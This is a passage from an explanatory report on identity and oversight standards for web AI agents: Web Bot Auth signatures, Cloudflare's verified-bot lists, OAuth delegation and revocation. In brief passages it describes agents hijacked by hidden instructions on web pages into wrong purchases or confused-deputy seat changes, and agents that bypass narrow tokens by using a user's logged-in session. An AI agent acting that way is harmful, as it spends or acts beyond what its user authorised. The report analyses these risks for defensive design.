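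Patton, who works for Cloudflare, wrote to another IETF group that he and Hoyland feared the signatures might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection. But many sites sit behind a company like Cloudflare, where the agent's encrypted connection ends. The site has a different connection, so it could not easily run the check. Meunier and Major keep everything in the HTTP message, and their September text does not tie signatures to the connection.

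Meunier and Major reject reusing signatures, because a signature that an agent uses repeatedly is in effect a bearer token. Reuse would save bytes, since modern versions of HTTP compress repeated headers to almost nothing, while a fresh signature adds bytes to every request.

### A stolen key

Unlike someone who copies a signature, someone who steals the private key can sign new requests to any site, with any content, and every one will pass as the operator's.

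The draft's only remedy for a stolen key is for the operator to remove it from its directory. Suppose the operator discovers the theft at noon on Tuesday and removes the key at once. The airline fetched the directory at 11:59 that morning, with permission to keep its copy for 86,400 seconds (24 hours), so its server will keep accepting the thief's signatures until 11:59 on Wednesday. Another site, whose copy expires at 12:01 on Tuesday, will stop accepting them almost immediately. The thief can also use the key in the time between the theft and its discovery.

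Meunier and Major acknowledge that removing a key does not revoke it, and they define no way to revoke one. The protocol gives the operator no way to warn the sites that hold a copy of the key, and the operator may not even know which sites those are. It could phone the largest companies that check signatures, but it would have to do so outside the protocol.

The 24-hour figure comes from a sample directory in the draft, and operators may choose a shorter period. With a five-minute limit, a stolen key would normally stop working within five minutes after the operator removes it from the directory. But each busy site would have to fetch the directory up to 288 times a day, and a brief outage at the operator would be more likely to stop sites from verifying requests.

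Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that works faster. Short lifetimes help against copied signatures but do little against a stolen key, because the thief can put new dates in each new signature. A site can immediately block the operator's URL, but this also turns away all the operator's honest agents.

One rule in the draft may lengthen the delay. If a site tries to refresh its copy and the directory doesn't respond, the site must keep the old entry, because otherwise any outage would cancel an operator's keys everywhere. A thief who could also knock the directory offline might therefore use the key for longer than 24 hours. Elsewhere, Meunier and Major treat the lifetime of the copy as the upper limit on the delay, which is hard to reconcile with this rule.

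### An agent and a remote browser

Many agents use a browser rented from another company. Rijo reports that Amazon's browser service signs its traffic with the service's own key, and that Amazon plans to add separate keys for customers. With a shared key, a website can tell that the traffic comes from Amazon's service but not which customer's agent is using it.

Meunier and Major give an example in which both parties sign. Alice's agent, with keys at agent.alice.example, sends a request through a remote browser with keys at browser.example. Each adds its own signature:

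| Part of the request | Agent's signature covers it | Browser's signature covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request, host name and path | Yes | Yes |
| Pointer to the agent's keys | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's Signature-Input and Signature | No | Yes |
| Pointer to the browser's keys | No | Yes |

The browser has to cover everything that the agent covered, as well as the agent's signature. A signature is a string of bytes, and nobody can tell from the string alone which message it belongs to. If the browser signed only that string and the list of component names, someone could move the whole set of headers to a different request and the browser's signature would still pass. (The example leaves out the expiry times that the draft makes compulsory elsewhere. Its authors describe the signature values as illustrative.)

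The website checks each signature separately. If both are valid, they show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent authorized the browser to act for it. The agent's signature doesn't mention browser.example, and the browser company could produce the same headers from an intercepted copy of the agent's signed request. To prove delegation, Alice's agent would have to sign a statement that named the browser and set out what the browser was allowed to do.

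Meunier and Major leave such statements to another specification. Other IETF groups are working on the problem. Flanagan describes identifying agents as a recurring theme of the IETF's November 2026 meeting, with sessions on OAuth and on tracing delegation.

### Requests without a signature

Most requests on the web carry no signature. According to Meunier and Major, a site that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". The sender may be a person or a program, and a program that doesn't sign isn't necessarily trying to hide. A site may ask for a signature by returning an error with a header that describes what it wants. If it doesn't receive one, it has only the methods available before the protocol existed, such as checking IP addresses and reputation records.

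The reasoning is sound as long as few agents sign. If nearly all reputable operators signed their requests, an unsigned request that looked automated would be some evidence against its sender, regardless of the draft's advice. Sites can already refuse unsigned requests, since Meunier and Major leave that decision to them.

Signing reduces privacy for some people. Customers of a large hosted agent keep some privacy because they all share the operator's URL, but someone who runs an agent from a personal domain shows that domain's URL to every site the agent visits. Changing keys does not help, because the URL stays the same. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to one person and suggest keys that stand for a company or a role. They say anyone who wants to remain anonymous should choose another protocol. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes one that would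 let sites limit automated traffic without tying a request to a particular sender.

### The working group's first year

Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts, one on signing requests and one on key directories, to the IETF's HTTP group on May 15, 2025, along with a live demonstration. Agents that work for individual users were at first a secondary concern. In an early request for a meeting, Nottingham called "agentic" uses uncertain and complex, and wanted to leave most of them out. At a meeting in July 2025, Cloudflare, the BBC, Vercel, Google and OpenAI all presented uses for the protocol. When the IESG formed the working group on October 23, its charter included agents that retrieve or interact with content for end users. The design still suits crawlers better, because a search company chooses what its crawler fetches, while an agent's operator acts on a user's instructions.

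The charter, which the IESG's *WG Action* (2025) gives in full, rules out several other subjects besides the authentication of end users:

- Reputation. The group will not track how particular bots behave or rate them, so a forum that has had trouble with an agent gets no standard way to warn a shop.
- Intent. It will not define a vocabulary for what bots are trying to do. An agent may sign a header about its purpose, but no standard will fix what the words mean.
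- Bots that don't take part. The group will not work on telling them apart from ordinary browsers.
- Interfaces for software. If the airline built a separate interface for agents, or if two agents dealt with each other directly, authentication there would be outside the group's remit.

These limits keep the task small enough to finish, but a completed standard would leave the hardest parts of oversight to others, including what to do about agents whose operators do not want to be found.

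According to the minutes of the group's first meeting after its formation, in Montréal on November 4, 2025, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the drafts and asked the group to define the problem first. Campbell thought mutual TLS would do the job with fewer resources. Alissa Cooper questioned whether sites cared who a bot was or only how it behaved, and considered identity a poor proxy for behaviour. Daniel Gillmor imagined Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, using a bot to check the prices an anonymous shopper would see. The check would be worthless if the shop could force the bot to identify itself.

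Gillmor also feared that the main effect would be a fast lane for well-resourced companies. Nottingham accepted the risk of concentration, since established bots would build up a reputation over time. The chairs skipped the detailed presentations and concluded that many people in the room disagreed with the charter itself. The EFF, a digital rights group, has since argued outside the IETF that automated access helps journalists, researchers and archives, and that publishers and large technology companies are threatening that access.

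Signing is voluntary, and the draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned visitors worse, which is a fair reply to the Consumer Reports objection. But a shop that wants to keep price checkers out can treat unsigned visitors worse without any grounds from the draft. Whether the objection proves right will depend on how many sites start to demand signatures, which nobody at the IETF can control.

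The dispute delayed the group. An interim meeting in spring 2026 was still largely about use cases. The IETF (2026) agenda for July 22 allotted 40 minutes each to the signature draft and the anonymous alternative. Meunier and Major merged the key directory into their main draft that summer, and the group adopted the result on September 1. Rijo points out that the group had by then gone about ten months without a document of its own.

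All the group's milestones for 2026 called for it to send finished work to the IESG for approval:

| Due | What the group was to send | State of the work in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | A standard for authenticating automated clients | Newly adopted as a working-group draft, not yet with the IESG |
| April 2026 | A standard for giving sites more information about a bot | Proposals from individuals, none adopted |
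| August 2026 | Guidance on operations, including key management and effects on the openness of the web | Proposals from individuals, none adopted |

The *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a machine-readable format for an operator to describe its bot, is one candidate for the second item. It could supply some of the information a signature lacks, such as a contact, though this would be self-reported. For the third item, *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) addresses the case in which a third party hosts the directory. That would be convenient for small operators, but whoever controls the directory can add their own key and sign as the operator.

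Rijo dates Cloudflare's use of the signatures in its programme for verified bots to July 1, 2025, nearly four months before the working group existed. Because companies adopted the signatures this early, software already in use does not always match the draft. Some agents still send Signature-Agent as a bare URL, without the label that the current version requires, and Meunier and Major allow sites to keep accepting that form.

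## Who decides which signed agents are let in

If Ruth's agent signs its request, the airline learns a web address, operator.example, but not whether to trust it. The airline can research the company behind the address, wait to see how the agent behaves, or consult a list that someone else keeps, such as Cloudflare's. According to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, more than 20% of web domains are behind Cloudflare. Its decision about one agent can therefore affect a large part of the web.

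### How an agent gets onto Cloudflare's list

Cloudflare's list began with "verified bots", such as search crawlers, which do one job for the company that runs them. Agents didn't fit this class well because their users direct them, so in August 2025 Cloudflare added a class called "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* gives three conditions for joining: end users generally direct the agent, the platform it runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare also listed its own remote browser service.

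On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare merged the two classes. Every approved bot or agent is now labeled "Verified", with a second label of "Direct" if only its operator can direct it or "Intermediary" if many end users can, as with ChatGPT agent.

Cloudflare's current policy, *Verified bots*, has two requirements. First, a bot must identify itself honestly. Its operator can meet this requirement with a Web Bot Auth signature, with a published IP list and a stable User-Agent, or with reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name registered for an IP address. Second, the bot must not behave abusively, and a signature has no bearing on this. The bot must obey robots.txt and keep to a reasonable rate of requests, and Cloudflare must not have seen it attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences.

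Operators apply to Cloudflare through a form, declaring who runs the bot, what it does, how it uses what it reads and how it proves its identity. According to Laxman's *BotBase for Operators*, staff used to review every application by hand, but the number of new bots submitted each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023. Software now makes the first checks, looking for duplicates and overlapping User-Agent patterns and testing whether the claimed proof of identity works. Cloudflare can immediately list a bot whose application passes, and staff review applications that raise questions.

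These automated checks concern identity rather than conduct, so the second requirement probably matters most after approval. Laxman mentions "hundreds of bots" in the directory but gives no acceptance rate. Laxman also promises rejected applicants a reason, but Cloudflare has told applicants on a help page that the dashboard does not show one and to contact support.

### How an agent loses its place

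Cloudflare removes a service that breaches the requirements. Its examples of breaches include traffic that does not match the declared purpose, unpatched vulnerabilities, and IP addresses that an attacker has taken over. An honest operator could therefore lose its place because of an attacker's takeover. If someone steals a service's signing key, removing the service could protect every site that relies on Cloudflare's checks.

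In 2025 Cloudflare removed the crawler of Perplexity, the AI search company, from its list of verified bots. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Delists And Blocks Perplexity From Crawling Websites* reports that Cloudflare investigated after its users complained that Perplexity was violating robots.txt. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) adds that Cloudflare documented crawling under the User-Agent of an ordinary Chrome browser after sites had blocked the declared crawler. Delisting a crawler does not stop requests that no longer identify themselves as coming from it, so Cloudflare also had to detect and block the disguised requests.

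On October 16, 2026, Cloudflare described a more gradual measure. An internal system already tracks whether verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site returns error 429, "Too Many Requests". Cloudflare plans to use this data to give each bot a public "trust band". Customers would later be able to choose the band below which their sites treat a bot differently, but Cloudflare has set no date for this.

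### What a listed agent gains

Cloudflare used to let verified bots in by default. Lee and Becker explain that since July 2026 verification only makes a bot eligible, and that it gets in if the site allows its category, such as Search, Agent or Training. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. For domains that join on or after September 15, 2026, it also blocks agents and training crawlers by default on pages with ads, reasoning that the owner wants people to see those pages. Owners can change these settings, even on the free plan, and large customers can write a rule for one named bot.

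Suppose Ruth's agent is verified and first visits a fare-comparison site that joined Cloudflare in October, shows ads and has kept the default settings. Cloudflare blocks the agent. The same agent can then book on the airline's site if that site allows agents.

A site may trust an intermediary's operator but still distrust some of its users. Cloudflare is experimenting with a header that would name the party behind a request. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one account behind a shared agent.

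### Who signs, and how much of their traffic

Google added Google-Agent to its crawling documentation in March 2026 and instructions for checking its signatures in May. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the company signs only "a subset" of Google-Agent's requests, under the address https://agent.bot.goog, and that some of its other bots do not sign at all. It does not give the size of the subset.

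Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agent strings as well as signatures, because the protocol may still change and sites have decades of systems built around the older checks. The older checks are also needed because Google so far signs only some of Google-Agent's requests. A site can use signatures to confirm those requests, but it can't reject every unsigned request as fake without turning away genuine ones. An impostor can therefore leave the signature out, and the site has to catch it with the older checks.

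For requests that need a fast answer, Google suggests that a site respond first, check the signature afterwards, and apply any penalty to the sender's later requests. This may be acceptable when an agent is reading a page, but the check would come too late for a purchase.

ChatGPT agent and the browser service in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, also sign their requests. Rijo reports that Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support for the protocol. As with Google, figures for the share of traffic that OpenAI and Amazon sign are missing, so a list of companies that support signing is little help in estimating how many of the agents reaching a site will sign their requests.

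### A common format for describing agents and publishing lists

Sites don't have to depend on one company's directory. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a format that any operator could use to describe its agent and anyone could use to publish a list of agents. Guerreiro and Meunier work at Cloudflare, and Kirazci works at Amazon. The Internet-Draft, last updated on October 27, is their own proposal rather than a working-group document. Parts of it, including most of the privacy section, still read "TODO".

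The operator describes its agent in a short file called a Signature Agent Card. One for Ruth's agent might look like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://operator.example/agent",
  "client_name": "Example Travel Agent",
  "contacts": ["mailto:abuse@operator.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://operator.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
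    "rfc9309-compliance": true,
    "rate-expectation": "avg=1rps;max=5rps"
  }
}
```

The first line gives the card's own address, which must match the address where the site found it. The "jwks_uri" line points to the key directory. "Fetcher" means that a user triggers each request, unlike a "crawler", which scans sites by itself. The next line is a claim that the agent follows robots.txt, and the last gives the number of requests per second the site should expect. A card can also state the purpose of the visits and link to a list of IP addresses.

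The contact and nearly everything else on the card are optional. The draft defines no field for the company's legal name or for a way to stop the agent. Operators write their own cards, so Guerreiro and colleagues forbid sites from treating a claim, such as that an agent follows robots.txt, as verified behaviour.

A registry is a text file with one entry per line, usually the address of a card or key directory. Its publisher can put it on GitHub, on a file server or behind a login. An entry has no field for a rating or for the reason the agent is on the list, so a site that uses a registry has to find out what the publisher checks, if anything.

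An appendix to the draft outlines how a publisher could notify sites when it removes an entry from its list. Each site would then download the list again to confirm, and could learn of the removal sooner than if it had waited for its next usual download. The operator's signatures would still be valid, though, and each site would have to decide whether to refuse them because of the removal.

PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that Cloudflare's own list of trusted bots is available in the common format, so sites hosted by other companies can use it. Other organisations can publish competing lists with their own criteria, so the format requires no central authority. However, one list could still become so widely used that an agent can hardly work without being on it.

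### Whether a few companies will decide which agents work

In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Agent Community fears that Cloudflare already has too much power to decide which signed agents are let in. Agent Community supports signed requests but objects to one company vetting the agents, checking their signatures and selling sites the tools to act on the result. It argues that new and niche agents start at a disadvantage, and calls for a neutral directory.

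One of its complaints is about a minimum traffic requirement in an older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*. Bots had to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains so that they would show up in Cloudflare's sampled data. A personal agent could hardly have met this requirement. The July 2026 policy no longer lists it.

Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in these decisions, since it sells a remote browser service and judges competing services. None of the sources here reports that it has favoured its own. Its power to define categories is easier to see, because it can change the effect of a choice site owners have already made. Lee and Becker announced that from September 15, sites that had chosen to block training crawlers would also block Googlebot, which gathers pages for both search and training, unless their owners opted out beforehand.

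Anyone with a domain can publish a key and sign requests without asking permission. The working group's *DRAFT Charter* warned against new "choke points" around the identity of clients other than browsers, and asked for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and sites. But the group has excluded reputation from its work, so while it can keep the signing rules open, it has little say over the lists that companies build on them, where a choke point is most likely to form.

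Cloudflare replies that each site owner makes the final decision. The settings do allow this, but the owner of a small shop is unlikely to study hundreds of bots and may keep the defaults. Competing lists would help only if the companies that filter traffic made it easy to choose among them. Lee and Becker acknowledge that this kind of trust may not extend beyond users "who can afford to be identifiable", and suggest exploring private ways to limit traffic.

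The objection is therefore stronger against the lists than against the signatures. But weakening a dominant list would give operators less reason to fear removal from it. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth", and it deters because so many sites would act on it.

### Knowing who is calling but not what they intend

A second objection applies however many lists there are. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the identity systems now being built will show a site who is visiting but not whether to let them in. Cloudflare accepts the point in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), writing that identity alone "doesn't guarantee a bot will behave responsibly".

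Cloudflare's answer is to judge bots by their record. That works reasonably well for a crawler, because its past behaviour is a fair guide to what it will do next, but an agent's next action depends largely on its next user. If, hypothetically, one in 10,000 of an operator's users is a scammer, the operator's record may look excellent even while the scammer's agent is defrauding people.

The two behaviours in the planned trust band are also a poor guide to whether an agent will do harm. An agent hijacked by a malicious web page could obey robots.txt, send requests slowly and still buy the wrong ticket. Nor does ignoring robots.txt necessarily show bad intent. Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent* notes that Google-Agent does not follow the file, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's comparable fetchers do. On a literal reading of Cloudflare's policy, Google-Agent would fail the second requirement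 even though Google identifies it openly.

Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a set of slides about detecting abuse, proposed separating the traffic of an operator's different users under pseudonyms, so that a few bad users would not damage the reputation of the rest. It also called for a way for sites to tell an operator that a particular interaction had gone wrong. Such reports would be more useful for oversight than a score for the whole operator, because the operator could investigate the user or instance concerned. But they would arrive after the interaction, too late to stop a purchase that Ruth had not authorized.

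## OAuth, workload identity and audit records: proving who delegated what

An operator's signature and a good record may persuade the airline to let an agent in, but neither shows that Ruth asked for the booking or capped it at $400. OAuth is the usual way to prove a user's permission online, and it works well when one app deals with one service. It suits agents less well because many copies of the same software run at once, and an agent may hand part of its task to another agent, possibly at another company.

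### How a user grants limited access

The OAuth working group's charter, in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), gives the example of a photo-sharing site whose users want another company to print their private pictures. OAuth lets that company fetch the pictures without learning the users' passwords or gaining control of their accounts.

Suppose the airline offers agents a software interface that accepts OAuth. Ruth connects her travel agent to it once:

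1. The operator's software sends Ruth's browser to the airline's authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The request includes a client identifier, which names the software, and a list of scopes, which are the permissions it wants.
2. Ruth logs in and approves the list. Only the airline sees her password.
3. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through her browser, and the operator's software trades the code for an access token. It may also get a refresh token, with which it can obtain new access tokens without asking Ruth again.
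4. The software attaches the access token to each request. The airline's booking service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the action.

The airline can now tell the agent's purchases from Ruth's, which it could not do when the agent logged in with her password. Ruth can also disconnect the agent without changing her password.

The instances serving all the operator's customers may present the same client identifier, in which case the airline can again only block all of them or none. Flanagan reports that a joint session of two IETF groups in November 2026 discussed how loosely OAuth has distinguished a piece of software from one instance of it.

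Getting an identifier is also awkward, because developers traditionally register their software with each service in advance, which is impractical for an agent that may need any of thousands of services. The OAuth group has adopted a draft on client ID metadata documents, in which the client identifier is a URL. The service fetches a short file from that URL with the software's name, its keys and the addresses the service may send users back to. The Signature Agent Card that Guerreiro and colleagues proposed for Web Bot Auth has many of the same fields. The operator no longer has to register everywhere, but the software's instances still share one URL, and the service still has to decide whether to trust a company it has never dealt with.

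### Three tokens for one booking

Suppose Ruth connects the operator's software to her airline account at 15:00. The operator starts an instance, trip-71, for her booking. The instance buys the ticket and then asks a specialised agent at another company, seats.example, to move her to an aisle seat.

The instance could simply pass on its own token. The seat agent would then be able to book flights as well, and the airline could not tell the two agents apart. An OAuth extension called token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020, offers a better way. Someone who holds a token presents it to the authorization server and asks for a new one, meant for a particular party and purpose. Ruth's booking would produce three tokens:

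```
Token 1, for the operator's software
{"sub": "ruth",
 "client_id": "https://operator.example/agent",
 "scope": "flights.search bookings.create seats.change miles.read",
 "exp": 1796140800}

Token 2, for the instance
{"sub": "ruth",
 "scope": "flights.search bookings.create seats.change",
 "exp": 1796138100,
 "act": {"sub": "trip-71.operator.example"}}

Token 3, for the seat agent
{"sub": "ruth",
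 "scope": "seats.change",
 "exp": 1796137620,
 "act": {"sub": "seats.example",
         "act": {"sub": "trip-71.operator.example"}}}
```

The names, scopes and times are invented, and real tokens have more fields. The authorization server signs each token, so nobody can alter one unnoticed. Token 1 expires at 16:00, token 2 at 15:15 and token 3 at 15:07.

To get token 3, trip-71 sends token 2 to the authorization server, along with a credential that belongs to the seat agent and the single scope it is passing on. It then gives token 3 to the seat agent and keeps token 2.

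The "sub" field (for subject) names Ruth in all three tokens because the agents are acting on her behalf. The "act" field (for actor) names whoever is using the token now. In token 3, the outermost actor is the seat agent, and the actor nested inside it is the instance that delegated the task. If the seat agent brought in a fourth party, that party would become the outermost actor and the other two would each be nested one level deeper.

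The nested names help trace a seat change back to trip-71, but they do not affect access decisions. RFC 8693 requires services to base those decisions on the subject, the scope and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only.

The scopes shrink from four to three to one. *AI Identity*, the April 2026 survey of standards by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, calls this scope attenuation, meaning each delegation may narrow the permitted actions but never widen them. If the seat agent presents token 3 and asks for bookings.create, the authorization server should refuse. The booking service can't check this itself because token 3 does not contain token 2 for comparison, so the service has to trust that the authorization server applied the rule.

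Scopes are also coarse, so bookings.create lets the agent buy a $640 ticket as well as a $400 one. Another OAuth extension allows structured permissions that could include a price limit, but only if the airline supports it. Payment networks are developing signed purchase mandates for the same purpose.

### When the agents belong to different companies

In the example, the airline only had to trust itself because one authorization server issued every token. Delegation is harder to verify when a company receives a request that relies on another company's tokens. In the Internet-Draft *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) sets out ten requirements for verifying such requests and argues that no widely deployed mechanism meets them all. Reece deliberately doesn't propose a solution in the draft.

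Reece wants a service to be able to check a whole chain of delegation from what the agent presents, without contacting the company where the chain began. Contacting that company would slow every request, fail whenever its servers were down, and reveal to it when and where its agent was used. Without that contact, the chain itself must prove that no step widened the permissions and that nobody along the way replaced Ruth's name with someone else's. Token exchange gives an outsider neither proof. *AI Identity* adds that companies have no shared vocabulary of scopes. If one company uses the scope seats.change and another uses trip.manage, software cannot tell whether the second is wider.

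Reece also separates two checks that a service must make on each action: whether the agent may do this kind of thing, and whether the user is entitled to do it to this particular booking. Suppose the seat agent may change seats, and a malicious message gets it to request a change to a stranger's seat. If the airline checks only the agent's scope, the change goes through. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. Giving the agent all of Ruth's permissions would cover the second check, but anyone who hijacked the agent would then have them too.

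Cryptography cannot remove all need for trust between strangers. A service can find an unknown company's keys automatically, but at first contact someone has to confirm that the keys really belong to that company. Reece suggests that this has to happen only once, since later keys can be linked to the first, and that services can demand more assurance for riskier actions.

A more serious limit is that agents on the web can often get access without a token. Reece calls this ambient authority, meaning access that an agent gets from its surroundings, such as the user's saved password or a logged-in browser session. The Travel Weekly reporter's agent bought a ticket that way. If Ruth's agent holds a narrow token but also runs in a browser where she is logged in to the airline, it can bypass the token and use the website as Ruth. Reece leaves this problem out of scope. Solving it would require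 operators to run agents without such access, or websites to refuse it to agents, which a website can do only if it can recognise them.

### An identity for one running process

Before issuing token 3, the airline's authorization server needed proof that the new actor was the seat agent. Workload identity can provide that proof. A workload is a running program or service, and companies developed workload identity so that programs in their data centres could authenticate one another without shared passwords. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives a workload a name such as spiffe://operator.example/travel/trip-71 and a short-lived credential that ties the name to a key. WIMSE, the IETF group that met with the OAuth group in November, works on using such identities across systems and companies.

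*AI Identity* describes how SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, issues these credentials. The operator first registers a description of each legitimate workload, such as which cloud account it runs in and the hash of the package it was started from. When a process asks for a credential, a SPIRE program on the same machine inspects it and compares it with the registered description. A rogue process on that machine therefore cannot get another workload's credential just by asking for it. SPIRE's certificates expire after an hour by default, and a workload that is still running gets a new one before then.

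This comes closer to the instance IDs of Chan and colleagues than anything else in wide use. But instances have separate identities only if the operator names each one separately, and many services run hundreds of copies under one name. The operator also runs the system that assigns the names. The airline can learn from a SPIFFE credential that operator.example calls this process trip-71, but it has to trust the operator's claim that trip-71 is working for Ruth.

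Workload keys can also make stolen tokens less useful. DPoP, an existing OAuth alternative to bearer tokens, ties a token to a key that the software must prove it holds each time it uses the token. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the OAuth group discussed tying tokens to keys with HTTP signatures, which Web Bot Auth also uses. An agent could then use one kind of signature to prove both who operates it and that the token is its own.

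Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, goes further in a proposal called AAuth. Each agent would sign its requests with its own key and would not need to register with each service first. A companion draft defines a Signature-Key header, which contains the sender's public key or points to it. The service can use the key to recognise the same agent next time, but it learns who is behind the agent only if someone the service trusts has vouched for the key.

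All these methods authenticate what *AI Identity* calls the container rather than the content. If a web page hijacks the seat agent with hidden instructions, the process is still the one SPIRE inspected, and its credential and tokens remain valid.

Most of the work specific to agents is at an early stage:

| Work | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | One baseline that includes current security practice | OAuth group, due to go to the IESG in December 2026 |
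| Transaction tokens | Short-lived tokens that carry the user and purpose of a request through a company's internal services | OAuth group, due to go to the IESG in December 2026 |
| Client ID metadata documents | Client identifiers without advance registration | Draft adopted by the OAuth group |
| OAuth tokens with HTTP signatures | Another way to tie a token to a key | Proposal that the OAuth group discussed in September 2026 |
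| AAuth and Signature-Key | Signing keys for agents, and a header for conveying keys | Hardt's own drafts |
| AIMS | A design for agents that combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth | Individual draft whose security section still read "TODO" in April 2026 |
| Cross-organisation delegation | Requirements only | Reece's individual draft, August 2026 |

The parts that AIMS combines are more mature than the draft itself. According to *AI Identity*, the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production. The OAuth group's 2026 charter is its first to list authorizing automated agents as a task, including agents that act across several organisations. But the charter's three milestones are for other documents, so it sets no date for the work on agents.

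### Taking authority back

Suppose Ruth sees at 15:03 that trip-71 is looking at flights to Bermuda. She opens her airline account and disconnects the operator. The authorization server cancels token 1 and the refresh token, so the operator cannot get new tokens for her account.

The agents may still be able to act. To save time, many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without asking the authorization server whether the token is still valid. If the airline's booking service works this way, the seat agent can change seats until 15:07 and trip-71 can buy tickets until 15:15. RFC 8693 does not require that cancelling a token also cancel the tokens exchanged for it. So even a service that asks about every token will stop the two agents only if the authorization server has tracked which tokens came from which.

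Shorter token lifetimes narrow the gap but make the agent depend more on the authorization server. If tokens last five minutes, an agent needs 96 of them to work an eight-hour day, and it stops if the server is down when its current token expires.

Shared security signals are meant to help companies learn sooner that a session has been cancelled or an account stolen. Under an OpenID Foundation framework, the company that cancels the session or notices the theft sends a signed message to other companies that have subscribed. The airline could tell the operator that Ruth had disconnected it, or the operator could tell the airline that an attacker had taken over trip-71. Only subscribers receive these messages, and each decides how to respond.

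| Measure | Who can trigger it | How fast it works | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody has to, because the authorization server sets the time in advance | Minutes to hours | The agent, which can renew its access if it has a refresh token |
| Revocation | The software that holds the token, or the user through an account page | At once where services ask the authorization server, otherwise at expiry | The agent, its access to other services, and perhaps tokens it passed on |
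| Shared signal | A company that notices a problem and has subscribers | Often seconds, if the recipient acts | The agent, and its access to services that did not subscribe |
| Refusal to renew a workload credential | The operator | When the current credential expires, often within an hour | The process itself, which may still hold valid tokens |
| Ending the process | The operator | At once | Subagents elsewhere, and anything already bought |

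Only the last of these stops the program. An operator can get more control over the others by keeping the tokens in what *AI Identity* calls a token vault. The agent receives a meaningless reference in place of the token, and the vault makes each call to the airline on its behalf. The operator can cut the agent off by canceling the reference, which takes effect immediately, however the airline checks tokens. But the operator has to be willing to do this, and the vault can't control a subagent that already holds its own token.

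Reece describes the underlying tradeoff. A service that checks tokens without contacting another system is fast and private, but it may miss a recent cancellation. Reece proposes that each service keep a recent list of cancelled permissions and refuse to act when the list gets too old. The service would set the age limit, which could reasonably be an hour for a flight search and a minute for a purchase.

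### Approval and intent

Suppose the cheapest flight on Friday costs $640. A careful agent would ask Ruth before buying it, but she may have closed the browser hours ago. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards based on OAuth, addressed such cases in a 2025 paper on identity for agents. According to *AI Identity*, that paper proposed that agents use tokens that name both user and agent, like tokens 2 and 3 above, instead of reusing the user's own token. For approvals, it relied on CIBA, an existing standard in which the agent sends a request directly to the authorization server. The server then shows a prompt on Ruth's phone and issues a token if she agrees.

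*AI Identity* objects that this cannot keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take. That is true of routine steps, since nobody will approve every search, but Ruth could easily answer one question about exceeding her budget. Reece's last requirement is designed for such exceptions. A user or company could mark certain actions as needing a person's approval at the moment they happen, and no agent further along the chain could remove the mark. Each approval would cover one exact action and work once. The screen must also show Ruth the action her approval will cover, or an agent could display a $400 fare and use her consent to buy the $640 one. Even then, Reece points out, the evidence proves only which presentation of the action the system committed to, not that it appeared on her screen or that she understood it.

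For the many actions that nobody approves individually, the service can rely only on the token. The token can show that the agent may create bookings, but the airline cannot tell whether Ruth intended this one. *AI Identity* describes a related weakness in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular standard for connecting agents to tools. Once an agent has logged in to an MCP server, it can typically use every tool there, and its tool calls include no reference to the consent that justified them.

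The survey draws on about 80 sources and rates ten standards and guidelines. It judges only WIMSE and SPIFFE ready for use, and only for identity. It rates OAuth "partial" because OAuth handles a single delegation well but longer chains poorly. The survey lists five gaps: verifying intent, accountability when agents delegate to other agents, the integrity of an agent's identity, the enforcement of governance, and operational sustainability. It concludes that engineering alone will not close them. That conclusion seems too pessimistic about delegation, where a common token format and an agreed list of scopes would solve much of the problem. It is more convincing about intent, because even a more detailed token would cover only the limits Ruth thought to state.

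Many organisations do not yet use what already exists. The survey cites an industry report suggesting that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. When agents share a key, the service they connect to cannot tell them apart, and cancelling the key stops them all.

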